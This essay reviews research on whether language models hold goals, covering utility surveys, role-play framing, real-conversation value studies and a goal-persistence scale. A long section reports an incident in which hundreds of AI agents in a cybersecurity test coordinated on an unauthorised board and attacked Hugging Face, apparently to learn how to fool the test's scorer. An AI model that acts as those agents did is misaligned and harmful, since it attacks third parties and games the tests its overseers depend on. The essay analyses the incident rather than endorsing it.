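The lack of cycles in the models' preferences shows that they have an ordering, but not that the ordering is related to goals. A model that always picked the shorter description would have no cycles either. Mazeika and colleagues have better evidence from lotteries, where they found a pattern that a preference for short descriptions wouldn't produce. If a model values outcomes consistently, a 50 per cent chance of $100 should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing, and larger models came closer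 to this. The pattern also appeared when the question gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of particular candidates winning, weighted by how likely each was.

In a further test, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to a good or a bad ending. Larger models' valuations of the starting situations more closely matched the endings those situations were likely to lead to. The match disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. The models' answers therefore seem to depend on the probabilities they assign to each ending, so their world model is part of the context for these preferences.

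All these tests used the same "A" or "B" format. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a certain museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is fairly good for a different kind of question, but the free answer and the ranking still disagreed in many cases, just as people's choices between bets sometimes conflict with the prices they put on them.

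### Answers that change with the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) were much less favourable to such surveys in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They examined the questionnaires researchers use to decide which human cultures a model's values resemble. The results changed considerably with the format of the questions. A model's resemblance to a culture on some issues also poorly predicted its resemblance on others.

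These findings conflict less with those of Mazeika and colleagues than they appear to. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes in the order x, y, z when it compares them in pairs by answering "A" or "B", but in the order z, y, x when it scores each out of ten. Its preferences contain no cycles in either format, so each format yields a valid utility function, but the two functions rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Coherence within one format is therefore not evidence of stability across formats.

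The two papers conflict if the utilities are meant to describe what a model values regardless of how it is asked. Mazeika and colleagues lean towards this reading, since they conclude that value systems have emerged in models "in a meaningful sense". They have some support for it, because larger models answered more consistently across variations of the same comparison. But swapping the order of two options is a much smaller change than asking a different kind of question.

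The order of the options also affects what the utilities describe. Suppose a model always answers "A", the first option listed. When each pair is presented in both orders, the model picks each outcome half the time, so it appears indifferent, as would a model that answered at random. But if a user always listed the more expensive option first, the first model would always recommend it, while the random one would do so about half the time. Averaging over both orders is a sensible way to remove an effect that nobody considers a value, but it relies on a judgement about which of the model's responses count.

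Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that such a model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright, and they take the calculation to reveal values that the denial hides. But the denial is also an answer to a question about the model's preferences. One could just as well say that the model values lives equally when it considers the matter directly and departs from this over a long series of forced choices.

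The exchange rates are also sensitive to small changes in the answers. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), so a rate of ten corresponds to a gap between b₁ and b₂ of about 2.3a. If a change of wording reduced the gap to 1.6a, the rate would fall to about five.

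It is also unclear how the models interpreted the question. The options were described as observations about the world, and the model had to choose which implied state of the world it preferred. News that doctors have saved ten people implies that ten people were in danger, so someone who values every life equally might prefer to hear that doctors had saved one. Preferring one piece of news to another is different from choosing whom to save. GPT-4o may still be biased between countries, but these problems make the figure of ten a poor prediction of how it would allocate medicine.

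### The model, the character and the prompt

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 150 proposals for US policy and asked various models to choose between them. They also had a single model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, answer as each of more than 30 political figures and party averages. The simulated politicians spread out from left to right, while most of the models answering without a role were close together. The same weights therefore produced many different rankings depending on the role given in the prompt, which raises the question of whose preferences the experiments measure.

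Mazeika and colleagues treat the ranking a model gives when it has no assigned role as the model's own. They found that simple probes could predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations, and did so better in larger models. They also found that different large models had similar rankings, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data. These results make the default ranking seem like a product of training. The case for calling it the model's own would be stronger if the probes could still find it while the model was answering as a senator who disagreed with it. If they found only the senator's ranking, the activations would be equally good evidence that the goals belonged to the senator.

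In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose that people should think of a chatbot as playing a character. They illustrate this with twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other has to guess it. A model can play the first part and answer every question sensibly. But if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it had not chosen a particular object.

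A character's goal could be unsettled in the same way. The first few lines of a conversation might suit a loyal adviser and a flatterer equally well, and nothing in the model may yet determine which one it will play. There would then be no fact for an observer to discover until the conversation had gone further. In the guessing game, a model avoids this problem if it starts by writing the object's name in a private note and reads the note before answering. Whether the model has a definite object may therefore depend on whether the note counts as part of the model.

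The role-play account is less persuasive if it suggests that the character's goals don't matter. An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want the crown, and nobody on stage dies, but if a model playing a ruthless trader has access to a bank account, the trades are real. The usual assistant character is also hard to distinguish from the model itself, because training has made it the default in nearly every conversation. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that developers start with a model that predicts text and train it further to follow instructions and satisfy people's preferences, and that they now also use "character training" to shape its personality and values.

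*On Goal-Models*, a self-published essay, suggests why characters might matter so much. It argues that people choose goals and plans that fit how they see themselves, such as "I'm a good person", and keep adjusting their lives to maintain that self-image. When a reader asks below the essay where such identities come from, the reply is that people prefer identities that fit their previous ones, and that the process ultimately goes back to what their brains rewarded. The essay is about people and offers no experiments. If language models work similarly, changing a model's character would change its goals even if its instructions stayed the same, although the character would still come from training.

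It may be better to attribute a goal to the model together with its prompt. The weights determine how the model responds to every possible prompt, much as narrow content determines what Oscar would want on every possible planet, but they need not give the model the same goal under every prompt. The prompt alone isn't enough either. In the inoculation experiments, the prompt "You are Bob" had little effect on a model until it had learned that Bob speaks Spanish.

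This view would fit almost any evidence, because it allows each combination of model and prompt to have its own goal. It is useful only if the goals vary in some regular way. The simulated politicians' rankings had a recognisable political structure, which suggests some regularity. But Khan and colleagues found that models behaved erratically when prompted to take the perspective of a particular culture, so a prompt such as "answer as a Brazilian would" may not give the model a stable set of preferences.

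A goal that belongs to the model should persist when the model plays a different character, while a goal that belongs to the character should reappear when a different model plays the same part. For example, if one model tries to protect its user's privacy when playing a doctor, a pirate and a spy, but other models do so only when playing the doctor, it would be reasonable to say that the first model cares about privacy and that in the others only the doctor character does. Some of a model's goals could belong to the model and others to the characters it plays.

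### Values in real conversations

Survey questions cover outcomes that few users will ever mention. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied real conversations instead, using hundreds of thousands of them with Claude, Anthropic's language model. They used a language model to identify the values in Claude's replies, so that people didn't have to read users' private messages. They counted any consideration about what is good or desirable as a value if Claude stated it or demonstrated it in a reply. They started without a fixed list, found 3,307 different values, and grouped them into a hierarchy.

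Some values, such as transparency, appeared across many kinds of conversation, but many others were tied to particular tasks. Healthy boundaries came up when people asked for relationship advice, and historical accuracy came up when they asked about controversial events. Harm prevention was prominent when Claude resisted what a user wanted.

A question about a spreadsheet gives Claude no opportunity to show a concern for healthy boundaries, just as a maze without cheese gives a mouse no opportunity to show that it wants cheese. So if Claude shows this concern when someone mentions a boyfriend but not when they ask about a spreadsheet, it doesn't follow that the concern comes and goes. Historical accuracy may likewise be a general concern for truth, labeled to suit a question about history. Whether these count as one value or two depends partly on how finely the labeling program divides values.

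The study is observational. People who want advice about relationships differ from people who want help with spreadsheets, and they write differently, so the task, the user and the prompt all change together. To find out which of the three affects Claude's values, researchers would have to change one at a time. The study is much better evidence of which values users encounter than of what produces them. A value that appears in nearly every kind of conversation is a good candidate for a disposition of the model or its usual character, but the evidence covers only the situations in which people were using the model.

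### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concludes that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less at stealing solutions.

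Levine describes the same events differently, writing that hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from a human. He uses the case to argue against the view that software can't have goals of its own and that any goal belongs to its operator. He accepts that view for calculators, but observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

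The two descriptions mostly differ in level of detail, like saying that a man wants to catch a train and that he wants to get to Leeds. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. They still wanted to pass, so they wanted to fool the scorer. To do that they wanted to know how it worked, which they hoped to find out from Hugging Face. An agent could have all these goals at once. Levine describes a step near the end of this chain, and Wijk and colleagues give the reason for taking it.

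The choice of step still matters for prediction. Suppose somebody had given the agents a complete description of the scorer halfway through the attack. Most of them should have lost interest in Hugging Face if they wanted information about the scorer, but carried on if hacking the site had become a goal in itself. Nobody ran this experiment. Activity against the site fell after the attack failed to produce much useful information about the scorer, but many agents' runs had also ended by then, including those of the main coordinators, so the fall is weak evidence that the agents wanted the information.

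There is better evidence that the agents did not mainly want solutions. They already knew how to produce the correct final answers, but they didn't expect these to be enough because they believed the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its answer. More answers of the same kind would have been of little use to them, but knowing what the scorer checked might have helped.

Wijk and colleagues also had AI analysis agents read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each one's apparent reasons for joining. An agent could have several labels.

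| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 had both of the first two labels, since 97 and 89 add up to 186. The conclusion that one motive was more important therefore depends on an analysis agent's choice of a primary motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for around 60 per cent and solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues say that these two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want to see other agents' records to learn about the scorer. They also found that many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would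 help and just hoped to find something interesting. Asking for the primary motive of such an agent is rather like making a model answer "A" or "B", because it produces an answer whether or not the agent had ranked its reasons.

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels in detail, and they warn that their analysis agents made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The labels also depend heavily on the attacking agents' written reasoning, which is good evidence of the considerations they mentioned but may leave out others that affected them.

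Levine cites the report by Wijk and colleagues as his source, so his account is not an independent check on its findings. His claim that the goal was "supplied by another AI agent" suggests an instruction from one source, which is simpler than the evidence in the report. Only 25 of the 100 agents had the label for an assignment or a division of labour. Others read about the attack on the message board and joined without being told to. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board in the main period of the attack joined quickly, so other agents clearly influenced them. But many seem to have taken up an existing project that fitted a purpose they already had.

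In a sense, people did supply that purpose. OpenAI's researchers had given each agent a task, and an agent being tested would understandably want to pass, even though the instructions said to use only the intended method. Levine is right that no human supplied the goal of attacking Hugging Face. Whether a human supplied the goal that the attack served depends on whether "pass the test" is the same goal as "complete the task as instructed". The two lead to the same behaviour unless the task is impossible.

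### One agent or hundreds

The two descriptions also leave open whether to treat each agent separately or the whole group as one agent. The agents often wrote about helping "the collective", and some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. This is surprising if each agent's only goal was to pass its own test, but not if the group was a single agent trying to find a general way of passing, since it could sacrifice one member's task as a chess player gives up a pawn.

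But the volunteers often had little to lose. One agent agreed to a sacrifice after reasoning that its own prospects were probably already close to nothing. Another had invented a risky type of experiment that several others tried, but it cancelled its own attempt because the likely benefit didn't justify the risk to its task. Agents in the group also argued, broke promises and undid one another's work. Treating the group as a single agent helps predict its large projects, while treating each member as an agent better predicts who will back out. An observer can use both boundaries, depending on what they want to predict.

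The attack is also relevant to whether goals belong to models. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a single internal OpenAI model with the same weights, but they still had to persuade one another. One agent asked for permission to email the owner of a dataset, and another refused because it considered this manipulation. One agent decided that the attack was malicious and did not take part. If the goal of attacking Hugging Face had been in the weights, the copies would have had little reason to disagree.

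The copies differed mostly in what each had read and done so far, and somewhat because of randomness in how models generate text. This fits the view that the goal belonged to the model together with its context. The readiness to help other agents more likely comes from the model itself, because it appeared in so many copies with different tasks. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This training might explain the readiness to help, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate it.

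### Grading whether a goal persists

Some goals therefore last only as long as a particular conversation or task, and regulators might want to know which systems have more lasting ones. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a protocol for this, FIT-Eval, which scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. Evaluators would use only the system's behaviour, such as whether it returns to its objective after an interruption, so they would not need access to its weights.

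The scores for purpose come closest to measuring how much a goal depends on context. A system scores 0 if it only reacts, and 1 if it can restate a goal but is easily redirected. It scores 2 if it keeps to a goal within a single context or for a short time, and 3 if it does so despite distractions or moderate disturbances. It scores 4 if it forms robust, persistent policies that generalise across contexts.

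A single overall score can hide whether a system keeps its goals across contexts. Chiappetta and Mahari average five scores and convert the result into a level, with 3.6 or more counting as the highest. A system that scores 2 for purpose and 4 for everything else averages 3.6, so it reaches the highest level even though it keeps its goals only within a single context. A system that scores 4 for purpose and 2 for everything else averages 2.4 and is two levels lower. Some of these combinations may be unlikely in practice, because the descriptions of the top scores for volition and coherence also refer to working across contexts. The separate scores are still a better guide to whether a system's goals persist.

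A high score for purpose also doesn't show that the system has the right goal. The CoinRun agent persistently went right wherever the coin was, which was the wrong policy. A low score isn't always bad either. FIT-Eval gives lower scores to systems that adopt the goal they encountered most recently, but a good assistant should drop a task when its user changes her mind. Evaluators can't tell whether a change of goal shows obedience or instability unless they know who is entitled to redirect the system.

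Researchers who score how well an agent pursues a goal also have to decide which goal to look for. The same behaviour can score differently on the same scale depending on that choice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would score badly if the goal was to complete their tasks as instructed, since messages from strangers drew them into something else. They would score well if the goal was to pass the test, which some of them pursued for days despite setbacks and interruptions.

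Chiappetta and Mahari present FIT-Eval as an unvalidated proposal. They say its tasks still need to be adapted to each field, nobody has established whether different evaluators would agree, and systems might behave differently when assessed. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, include the scale in a collection of methods for evaluating agents, which may lead more people to try it but doesn't make it more reliable. A useful first trial would be to give two groups of evaluators the same records without telling them the system's intended goal. If the groups named different goals and therefore scored purpose differently, agreeing on the wording of the five grades would not help much.
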